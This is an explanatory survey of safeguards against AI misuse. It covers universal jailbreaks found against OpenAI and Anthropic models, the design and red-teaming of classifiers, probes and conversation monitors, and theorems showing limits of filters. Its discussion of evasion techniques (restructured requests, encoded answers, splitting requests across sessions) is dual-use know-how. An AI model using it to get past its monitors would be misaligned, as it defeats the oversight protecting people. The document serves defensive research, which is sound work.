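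OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, all of which OpenAI then patched. One of the jailbreaks AISI found for GPT-5 evaded every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the model's system card.

OpenAI first ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks on a cybersecurity test with the best jailbreak found and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards running, the success rate was 10%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them.

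AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

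These results show that skilled testers could get past the system as a whole, but not whether the topic check failed, because OpenAI's summaries don't give the stage at which each jailbreak succeeded. A jailbreak that evades the topical classifier calls for a better first stage, while one that misleads the reasoning monitor calls for a better second stage or clearer rules.

### Stronger refusals in GPT-6 Astra

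For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6 and did further work on the model's own refusals. As mentioned earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of cybersecurity jailbreak requests and Astra refused 91.5%. These figures measure the models' own refusals, not how often the topical classifier recognises a restructured request.

The comparison may also exaggerate the improvement. For the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected the earlier models to score lower. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, which makes them a better test of whether Astra also refuses unfamiliar attacks. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several turns and differed considerably from those used in training.

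A determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, Astra would withstand ten attempts only 41% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are much harder to refuse than others, but a system that faces persistent attackers still needs its other layers. OpenAI has also given its monitors more context for users it considers high-risk, which could help expose a request spread over several messages.

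How much the refusals make up for a weak topic check depends on whether the two fail on the same requests. Suppose Astra refuses 91.5% of restructured requests and the cascade flags 45%, as in the earlier example. If their errors are independent, harmful answers reach the user in 8.5% × 55%, or about 4.7%, of cases. If the cascade flags only requests that Astra refuses anyway, the figure is 8.5%, and the cascade adds nothing. Karne found a pattern close to the second case in other models and classifiers. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less alike. This may not be enough for restructured requests, because a form missing from one set of training examples may also be missing from the other.

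## Does judging the request together with the answer close the gap?

A restructured request can hide its purpose from a classifier, but the guarded model has to infer that purpose before it can help, and its answer often shows signs of that purpose. Anthropic has therefore replaced its separate request and answer classifiers with ones that read both together. In its tests, red-teamers found serious weaknesses in the new systems about half as often as in the old one. However, that comparison is based on small counts, and experts outside the main test programme still found universal jailbreaks for one of the new systems.

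### Training data from written rules

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, are named after a "constitution", a list of written rules about which content to permit and which to restrict. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the training data came from a language model without refusal training, which used the rules to write requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then translated and paraphrased this material, rewrote it in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks.

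This method partly makes up for forms missing from the training data, because the classifier is trained on the same content in many forms. Its robustness generally improved as Anthropic added more kinds of transformation. The rules for permitted content also matter, because they add many harmless texts on the same topic to the training data. If the cooking website trained a classifier this way, its rules would forbid help with baking bread but allow questions about bread riots and coeliac disease. A classifier that reacted only to the topic would misclassify those questions.

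The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier produced a new score after every token, estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful, so the system could stop the guarded model mid-sentence. On a sample of red-teamers' prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's own refusals, 2% with the request classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The request classifier stopped most of the attacks that got past the model's refusals, and the answer classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest.

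In the main test of this design, 183 active red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that worked on all ten. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered every question in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals and 23.7% to computation, but in the paper Anthropic tested it only with automated attacks.

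People got past a system of this kind when Anthropic opened one to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who passed at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with a strategy that Anthropic judged universal. Some of the most successful strategies disguised the answer so that the answer classifier did not recognise it.

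### What separate classifiers miss

Anthropic kept testing the two-classifier design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses in it. The request classifier can miss a request whose parts look harmless on their own, like the cooking website visitor's reorganised request. The answer classifier can miss an answer that makes sense only when read with the request.

Such answers are common in ordinary conversation. If someone asks how many times to let dough rise, "Twice, with an hour in between" is useful baking advice. A classifier that receives only those six words can't distinguish baking advice from medical advice or a bus timetable.

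Running one classifier on the request and another on the answer doesn't help when the evidence of harm lies in how the two relate. If the request scores 0.2 for harm and the answer scores 0.1, the higher score is still only 0.2. Scoring the segments of a request separately fails for the same reason.

Anthropic had foreseen part of the problem and trained the 2025 request classifier to block requests that tried to set up a coded exchange, or to make the answer unintelligible to anyone who hadn't read the request. But the classifier had to recognise such an arrangement before there was any answer to examine.

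### The exchange classifier

An exchange classifier scores the request alone before the guarded model starts to write. It then scores the request together with the answer so far after each new batch of tokens, and the system stops the answer if the score crosses the threshold.

The request and the answer each help to interpret the other. The guarded model has to reassemble a restructured request to answer it, and traces of that work often appear in the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that many attacks became detectable once the answer had begun, because the reassembled parts looked like the coded text that Anthropic had already trained its classifiers to block. The request supplies meaning that the answer leaves out. For example, "Twice, with an hour in between" is plainly about baking when read with the question about dough.

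The earlier limit on any rule that uses an embedding makes the advantage exact. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between harmful and harmless texts, which caps how far recall can exceed the false positive rate. Any rule that uses only the request, or only the answer, is also a rule about the pair, so

TV(pair) ≥ max[TV(request), TV(answer)]

Judging the request and answer together can raise TV from 0 to 1, the largest possible gain. This happens when every request and every answer is equally common in harmful and harmless exchanges, but no combination of the two occurs in both. A request classifier and an answer classifier would then each do no better than chance, while the best possible classifier of whole exchanges would make no errors.

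A real classifier falls short of that limit unless it can recognize the connection. Anthropic fine-tuned its exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and used it to guard the much more capable Claude Opus 4. The exchange classifier was Anthropic's ordinary request classifier, used unchanged and without special training on exchanges, because Anthropic found that it worked well when it received the answer too.

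Reading everything with a Haiku-sized model increased the classifiers' compute by 50%, because a smaller model had previously checked the answers. Anthropic then cut compute by a factor of 5.4 with a cascade, in which a small classifier screened all traffic and sent roughly 10% of it to a classifier about three times as large, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, since the new second-stage classifier used a third as much compute as the old one even without a first stage.

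### A probe that checks every token

The small first-stage classifier still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost, because it had to process every exchange. Anthropic replaced it with an activation probe, which uses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. At each token *t*, the probe calculates

*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*,  *p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

where *h*ₜ is a long list of the guarded model's internal states from all its layers, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. This is the same logistic regression that a similarity-based classifier can apply to an embedding. Here the input comes from the guarded model itself, and the probe repeats the calculation as the answer grows.

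A probe takes very little compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so during training Anthropic averaged the scores over 16 tokens:

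*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token has *z* = 10 and the fifteen before it have *z* = −4. The last token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.99%, but the average over all 16 is −3.1, which gives about 4%. A passage that is harmful throughout still scores high, because all 16 tokens contribute. Shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In use, the probe replaces this average with a running one that gives recent tokens more weight and needs only one stored number.

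Training is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score it token by token. Suppose two answers on the cooking website open with the same paragraph about how wheat grows. One continues with the history of farming and the other with a bread recipe, and only the answer with the recipe is labeled "forbidden". If every token counted equally, the probe would do best by giving the shared paragraph a probability of 0.5, although nothing in it is forbidden.

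Anthropic therefore weights the tokens by the probe's own scores. The training error for an exchange is

*L* = Σₜ *v*ₜ ℓ(*y*, *p̄*ₜ),  *v*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ e^(*z̄*ₛ)

where *y* is the label, *p̄*ₜ is the probability that corresponds to *z̄*ₜ, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. If *z̄* is −4 during the paragraph about wheat and 4 during the recipe, each token of the recipe gets about 3,000 times the weight of a token about wheat (e⁸ ≈ 2,981). The probe can then score the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, a confident false alarm anywhere gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty. That suits a system in which one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

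*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used to train it. With all layers included, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the one made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

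These results look much better than those of the probes described earlier, which failed on unfamiliar collections of prompts and often reacted to alarming words. Anthropic's probe had more varied training data and could use the answer as well as the request, so it had a chance to detect a meaning that emerged only in the answer. But its test was also easier in some ways. The exchanges were fixed, so nobody was adapting an attack to the probe, and they concerned the same kinds of weapons as the training data. Anthropic counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if the user might already have received something harmful, and it acknowledges that this may make the attack success rate too low.

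The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which suggests it still relies partly on topic. An average over all traffic would hide these extra false positives.

Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its final output. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes made other models' internal states represent a harmful request as harmless.

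### Combining the probe with a second classifier

In the final system, the probe screens all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2. The classifier's negative score offsets only part of the probe's positive score, and whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the threshold. The system blocks 0.05% of all traffic, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that the probe passes on.

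Combining scores helps most when the two detectors make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than the two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with the classifier also let fewer attacks through than using either one alone. Anthropic chose the weights that worked best on the same data it used to measure the result, which makes the gain look larger than it is. Equal weights did almost as well, though, so the exaggeration is probably small.

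The probe still caps recall, as OpenAI's topic check does in its cascade. But unlike a check on the request alone, the probe can flag the exchange at any token of the answer.

### Four systems under attack

Anthropic paid red-teamers to find strategies that would get four systems to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A *high-risk vulnerability* is a strategy that gets a system to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

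| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
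| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.0–2.8) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The counts, costs and refusal rates come from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The intervals follow from the counts if red-teamers' discoveries are independent events. All four intervals overlap.

The drop in computing is the clearest result in the table. Anthropic reports that the final system needs roughly 1% of the computing that Claude Opus 4 itself needs. With so small an overhead, a developer has little reason to save computing by checking only requests, or only those that seem to concern a sensitive topic.

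Anthropic also describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the 2025 system. The comparison is generous, because the older figure was an increase in refusals of about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's later version of the two-classifier design refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's rate is about 32% lower than that, but higher than the rates of the other two systems that read exchanges. All four rates are low enough for a public service, but none of them measures how often the system blocks a biologist or a chemist.

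### What the vulnerability counts can support

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt than the separate classifiers. The paper's published rates give a ratio of 2.1, but this difference is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would have about 25% of the 15 vulnerabilities on average, or between three and four, because it received about 25% of their combined attempts. It would have two or fewer about one time in four by chance. The same calculation for the final system, which had one of 14 vulnerabilities, gives about 15%. Neither comparison is convincing by itself.

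The evidence is stronger when the three systems that read exchanges count as one group. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers, which had 13 in 695,000. If there were no real difference, a result at least this favourable to the new systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. The new systems are therefore probably harder to defeat, but this is far from certain.

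Even this calculation wrongly treats the attempts as independent. One red-teamer may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the number of attempts overstates the number of different ideas tried. One talented participant could also account for several vulnerabilities, or happen to join one round and not another.

The systems also guarded different models. Anthropic doubts that this matters much, because its 2025 results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Claude Opus 4 is more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7 and presumably better at interpreting a restructured request, which would have made the exchange classifier's job harder. But it may also have refused more attacks itself, leaving fewer for the classifier to catch.

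Anthropic also changed the test between rounds. For the two later systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and lowered it for narrower ones. The lower reward may have led red-teamers to report fewer narrow strategies, which would make the later systems look more robust than they were. These red-teamers also received practice questions and grading criteria that improved their submissions, which would have the opposite effect.

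The time red-teamers needed is consistent with the counts. Four of the strategies against the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by the red-teamers' own estimates. Only one strategy did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found such a strategy for the two-stage cascade or the final system. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, after 30 hours.

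Results from outside the programme weaken that evidence. Expert red-teamers found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, although participants in the bounty programme had made 569,000 attempts on the same system without finding one. The final system has had about a third as many attempts, so the lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists, though it is better evidence that an ordinary user won't come across one.

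None of these figures measures recall on restructured requests separately. Anthropic introduced the exchange classifier to handle two kinds of disguise, but the red-teaming counts combine every kind of attack. A system could improve mainly by catching role-play and familiar templates, and the table would look the same. The theoretical case for reading the request and answer together is strong, and the results are consistent with it. Testing it directly would require comparing separate and joint classifiers on the same restructured requests at the same false positive rate, which these results don't do.

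### The cost of disguise to the attacker

A disguise can also fail by making the guarded model's answer worse. The model has to interpret an unusual request and perhaps write in an unusual form, which leaves it less able to deal with the actual question.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* measured the loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when the questions were in plain form. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% when the questions were restructured by two methods that had got past the older classifiers. Since each question has four options, guessing would give 25%. The model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing under one method and 49% under the other.

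Such a loss of accuracy matters most to people who can't check the answers. Suppose a project needs five independent answers to all be correct. The chance of that is about 22% at 74.2% accuracy, 2.8% at 49%, and 0.4% at 32.3%. *Constitutional Classifiers* uses a similar model of a multi-step process to argue that safeguards can greatly reduce the help a novice gets even when they let some information through. A classifier that forces attackers into more elaborate disguises could reduce harm in this way even if it doesn't flag the request.

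However, these results only partly reassure Anthropic's researchers. The two methods differed by 17 percentage points, which suggests to them that attackers could find others that preserve more of the model's ability. OpenAI's automated search seems to have done this for GPT-5.6 Sol, finding a jailbreak that barely reduced the model's success rate on a cybersecurity test. Models also keep improving, so a newer model that loses half its advantage when requests are disguised may still be more useful than an older one that loses nothing. And an expert who can recognise wrong answers could discard them and ask again.

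The experiment also leaves out the disguise that exchange classifiers are best placed to detect, in which a reader can understand the answer only with the request. Neither method produced such answers, so the experiment doesn't measure the downsides of this disguise.

### Claude Fable 5 and a wider safety margin

Anthropic's more recent safeguards rely partly on a lower threshold for blocking. For Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, Anthropic set its classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a *safety margin* and made it much larger than for any earlier model, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

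In cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The classifiers are meant to block the first two categories. As a safety margin, they also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, which Anthropic does not consider highly concerning, and Anthropic expects them to block some benign requests too. As with OpenAI's scale, a penetration tester and an intruder may send the same high-risk request. Reading the answer as well can show how the guarded model helped, but not whether the system's owner had given permission.

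Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards. Anthropic reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak and that many users complained the safeguards were too broad. The larger margin makes it hard to say how much of the robustness came from better classifiers, because any classifier catches more attacks if its operator accepts more false positives.

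Disputes over individual jailbreaks began soon after the launch. When a researcher claimed in June to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused. It said its strongest protections were separate classifiers that remain active when the model's own refusals fail. The distinction is sound, since a user can get a model to continue after a refusal without affecting a classifier that runs alongside it. A published conversation in which Fable 5 complies after refusing is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards were broken, unless it contains content the classifiers should have blocked.

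Amazon reported another bypass, which had larger consequences. It prompted US export controls, and the model returned to general use only in July. Anthropic (2026) maintained that the technique exposed only routine defensive work in the safety margin and none of the model's most dangerous abilities, but still trained a new classifier to block it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that this classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases.

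That figure shows how quickly a developer can repair a known weakness, which is one of the main advantages of a separate classifier. It is a poor guide to performance on the next technique, because recall is usually much higher on attacks that developers trained against than on new ones. It also leaves out the false positives that come with the repair. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so a false positive makes the answer somewhat worse but doesn't leave the user without one.

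Anthropic has since narrowed the margin in biology, evidently because the original one stopped too much beneficial work. It says the revised classifier reacts to many fewer harmless biology requests than the launch version did, while still blocking dual-use content.

### Self-assessment by the guarded model

An exchange classifier that is less capable than the model it protects can read the whole exchange and still fail to understand it. Anthropic's latest method avoids this by using the protected model itself as the classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system follows each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the safety of the whole conversation. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently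 a person should review the case. Users don't see the assessment.

The classifier and the guarded model now have the same abilities, so improving one improves the other. Classification takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read a short instruction and write a few more tokens.

A model that has just complied with a harmful request may still be able to recognise it as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models sometimes answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked separately, so a direct question about safety can bring out a judgement that didn't affect the answer. But if a restructured request misled the model about the request's purpose, the same misunderstanding could carry over into the assessment.

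On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger and more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the other classifier. A restructured request that both methods miss doesn't lower them, so true recall on such requests could be much lower. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

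A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for automatic blocking, since it is twenty times the share of all traffic that the system with the probe refused. Anthropic uses the assessments only to choose conversations for further investigation and leaves blocking to its real-time classifiers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. The method can lead to action against an account or to better training data for the classifiers, but only after the user has received the answer.

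### Harm spread over several conversations

Reading the parts of a request together helps only if the classifier receives all of them. An exchange classifier can connect a request with its answer, and self-assessment can connect the turns of a conversation, but neither can connect questions that someone asks in separate conversations or through several accounts. If the visitor to the cooking website asks about flour on Monday, yeast on Wednesday and oven temperatures on Friday, each exchange may be harmless by any reasonable rule.

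This is already a practical concern with agents, which can divide a long task among many sessions. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which attackers split the work between several AI agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public test of a monitoring system for business customers that looks for patterns across many requests. When the system finds one, it creates a report with the relevant transcripts for the customer's security team to review.

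A monitor that looks across requests has more evidence, but it also has more harmless combinations to misread. A baker, a brewer and a pupil with a school project may all ask about flour, yeast and heat in the same week. The monitor has to decide which requests belong to one project before it can judge the project's purpose, and a user can hide the connection by spreading requests across several accounts.

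## Are there disguised requests that no filter can catch?

In theory, a filter with less computing power than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful request, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A filter that judges each text separately also cannot stop a user from piecing together forbidden knowledge from harmless answers. Both arguments concern filters that work with restricted information, so a developer can partly overcome these limits by also giving the filter the model's internal states, its answer or the earlier conversation.

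### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that either rejects each prompt or passes it to a language model. They assume the filter runs much faster than the model. A developer who could build an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model, and would then have to make the filter safe. The filter's developers may query the model while training it, but once in use the filter lacks full access to the model's weights and internal workings. The filter must also accept nearly all harmless prompts, because otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

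The theorem also assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are cryptographic problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a certain amount of computing time. A well-known 1996 proposal for such puzzles relies on the unproven belief that one kind of calculation has no shortcut.

Given these assumptions, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts that work on it. No filter significantly faster than the model can tell these harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Producing the harmful prompts takes about as little computing as producing the harmless ones.

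On these prompts, the filter's recall can be only negligibly higher than its false positive rate. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless prompts would catch about 0.1% of the harmful ones. The earlier limit on rules that use an embedding arose because the encoder had discarded information. Here the prompt contains everything needed to recognise it as harmful, but the filter doesn't have enough time to do so. If the cooking website's classifier has a tenth of a second for each request and its assistant has a minute, a request that takes half a minute to identify as a question about bread will get past the classifier and still make sense to the assistant.

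### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that any model in use is like it. Ball and colleagues designed the model for their proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but they reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, a thief used a flaw once considered a theoretical edge case to steal more than $60 million from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter is unbeatable, but it doesn't show how often real requests will get past one.

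Suppose that a share *w* of harmful requests are undetectable and that a filter catches 95% of the rest. Its overall recall is then about

95% × (1 − *w*)

which is 94.9% if *w* is one in a thousand and 76% if *w* is one in five. The theorem is compatible with either value, and with *w* = 0 for every existing model. An ordinary attacker would have to find a request that works on a model nobody designed to accept it, and the answer would have to remain useful despite the disguise. Tests with real attackers are therefore better evidence about *w* than the theorem is, although one method that many people share could raise it quickly.

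Ball and colleagues also prove versions of this result that hold even for filters slower than the model, but these assume that the model actively cooperates with malicious users. Under further assumptions, the barrier remains even if the filter can rewrite prompts as well as reject them.

### Using the model's own computation

The most direct reply is to stop separating the filter from the model. Ball and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, arguing that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". An activation probe uses the computation the guarded model has already done on the request, and the theorem doesn't cover a filter with that access. A probe can still fail, because the model's activations may encode what a request means without encoding that it is harmful.

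The theorem also applies to cascades in which a small external classifier chooses what reaches the second stage. That classifier is the kind of weak filter the theorem describes, even if the second stage is as powerful as the guarded model. A probe is a better first stage in this respect.

A filter could also check the model's answer, but Ball and colleagues prove that this has limits too. Their theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, even if they use more computing power than the model. They show that for any language model, there exist a second model of similar speed and a standard of harm by which the second model's answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's answers.

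This theorem depends heavily on the standard of harm, which neither the model nor the filter has access to. Ball and colleagues concede that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A readable bread recipe is easy to judge, and much of what developers' written rules forbid presumably is too.

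However, the filter might not be able to read the recipe. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that reads only the answer, and a user who can have the model encode its answer in any reversible way. Any text the filter receives might then be a forbidden answer that the user knows how to decode. To be certain of stopping every forbidden answer, the filter would have to block all answers.

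The argument assumes a model that carries out such conversions without mistakes, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that existing models may not do so. They also note that the strict result doesn't apply to a filter that takes the request into account. An exchange classifier does this, and the request may reveal which form the user asked for.

Malware poses an additional difficulty, because a classical theorem in computing implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is permissible. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but that checking what a program does is still hard in practice.

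### Harmless answers that add up to a forbidden one

More computing power doesn't help a filter if each request is harmless on its own. A filter that examines one text at a time can at best guarantee that each text is permissible. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can ask for the parts of something forbidden in separate conversations and then combine them. If harmless users ask for the same parts, the filter is following its own rules correctly when it allows each request.

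The argument has a practical limit, because the user must know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Any model will supply the letters of the alphabet, but arranging them into a forbidden text requires already knowing the text. A visitor to the cooking website who learns about flour, yeast and ovens in separate conversations can bake a loaf only if she knows how to combine them. The greatest danger therefore comes from people with some expertise who lack a few pieces, though a novice may be able to get the overall plan from another model.

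Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, a field where people often have to manage risks they can't eliminate. They recommend monitoring users and controlling what each user and program can access, in addition to filtering text.

### Measuring how much an answer gives away

A filter that sorts answers into permitted and forbidden can't detect partial progress towards a forbidden answer. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures what the user learns. It distinguishes a *security adversary*, who tries to make a model produce a forbidden text, from an *inferential adversary*, who tries to work out the forbidden answer from the answers the model does give.

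Let *p*₀ be the probability that the user assigns to the correct forbidden answer before using the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

IIL = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

Suppose a visitor to the cooking website wants to know which of four oven temperatures suits a white loaf. She starts by guessing, so *p*₀ = 0.25. After several innocent questions about ovens, she is 90% sure of the right temperature. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × log(3.6), or about 1.15. If she had learned nothing, the leakage would be zero.

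Multiplying by *p*₁ keeps the measure from exaggerating small gains. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the leakage is 1.98 for the first and only 0.02 for the second, after which the user still has almost no idea of the answer.

With this measure, a defence can limit what users learn instead of searching for forbidden texts. If the expected leakage from any one answer is at most ε, then the expected leakage from *k* answers is at most

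*k*ε + (a term for dependence between the answers)

The second term is zero if the answers are independent, given what the user believed at the start. Even then, each answer can leak only 0.01 if the total across 100 questions is to stay below 1.

### Safety against usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that enforces such a limit. It returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty reply. The probability is

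*t* = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any single answer)

or 1 if the ratio is greater than 1. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.01, *t* is 2%, so a user gets a real answer to one question in fifty. Harmless users also lose 98% of the model's usefulness on every question to which the mechanism applies.

A better mechanism might be less wasteful, but Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper limit on how useful any mechanism that meets the safety condition can be. The most a harmless user can learn from an answer is the sum of ε, an allowance for how much her question and beliefs differ from an attacker's, and whatever the answer contributes to conclusions that are not forbidden. A pupil who asks about bread riots can still learn a great deal, but a brewer who needs the same fact about yeast as a baker cannot, because the limit on what the baker learns also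 applies to the brewer.

The safety condition is strict because it covers every possible set of questions and the starting beliefs that would help an attacker most. A real service might accept protection against most attackers. A developer also can't calculate the leakage exactly without knowing what each user believes.

The bound for many answers also assumes a mechanism without memory, since a user can open a new conversation for each question. If a visitor needs five facts to bake a loaf, a mechanism without memory has to restrict its answers about all five for everybody. A mechanism that kept a record of her questions could answer four in full and withhold the fifth, and people who needed only one or two of the facts would still get full answers.

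### Monitors that read the whole conversation

A *conversation monitor* has some of this memory, because it scores each message in light of earlier ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how much this helps. It used 582 harmful tasks for AI agents, each of which earlier researchers had split into three to thirteen innocuous-looking requests, and 583 harmless tasks for comparison. A language model played the agent and simulated its tools. A second version of the harmful tasks had unrelated harmless requests between the original ones.

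The monitors were also language models. They gave each message a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and flagged a conversation once a score reached the threshold. The table shows results for monitors built on Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, with at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Model calls | Recall | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
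| The agent's current message alone | 1 per agent message | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the intent of all the tasks together | 1 per message | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 1 per agent message | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a separate call extracts from the conversation | 2 per agent message | 93% | 50% |

Reading the conversation reduced the share of harmful tasks the monitor missed from 22% to between 4% and 7%. Judging the agent's action also worked against harmful instructions that reach the agent through a tool, for example in an email. The monitor that judged actions had an AUC of 98.5 against these, while the one that judged the tasks together scored 52, barely better than guessing.

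The last column counts a flag only if it falls between the agent's first harmful step and the step that completes the harmful goal. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparations that did no direct harm. Flagging these preparations could also stop harmless users, who make similar ones. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags, and one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

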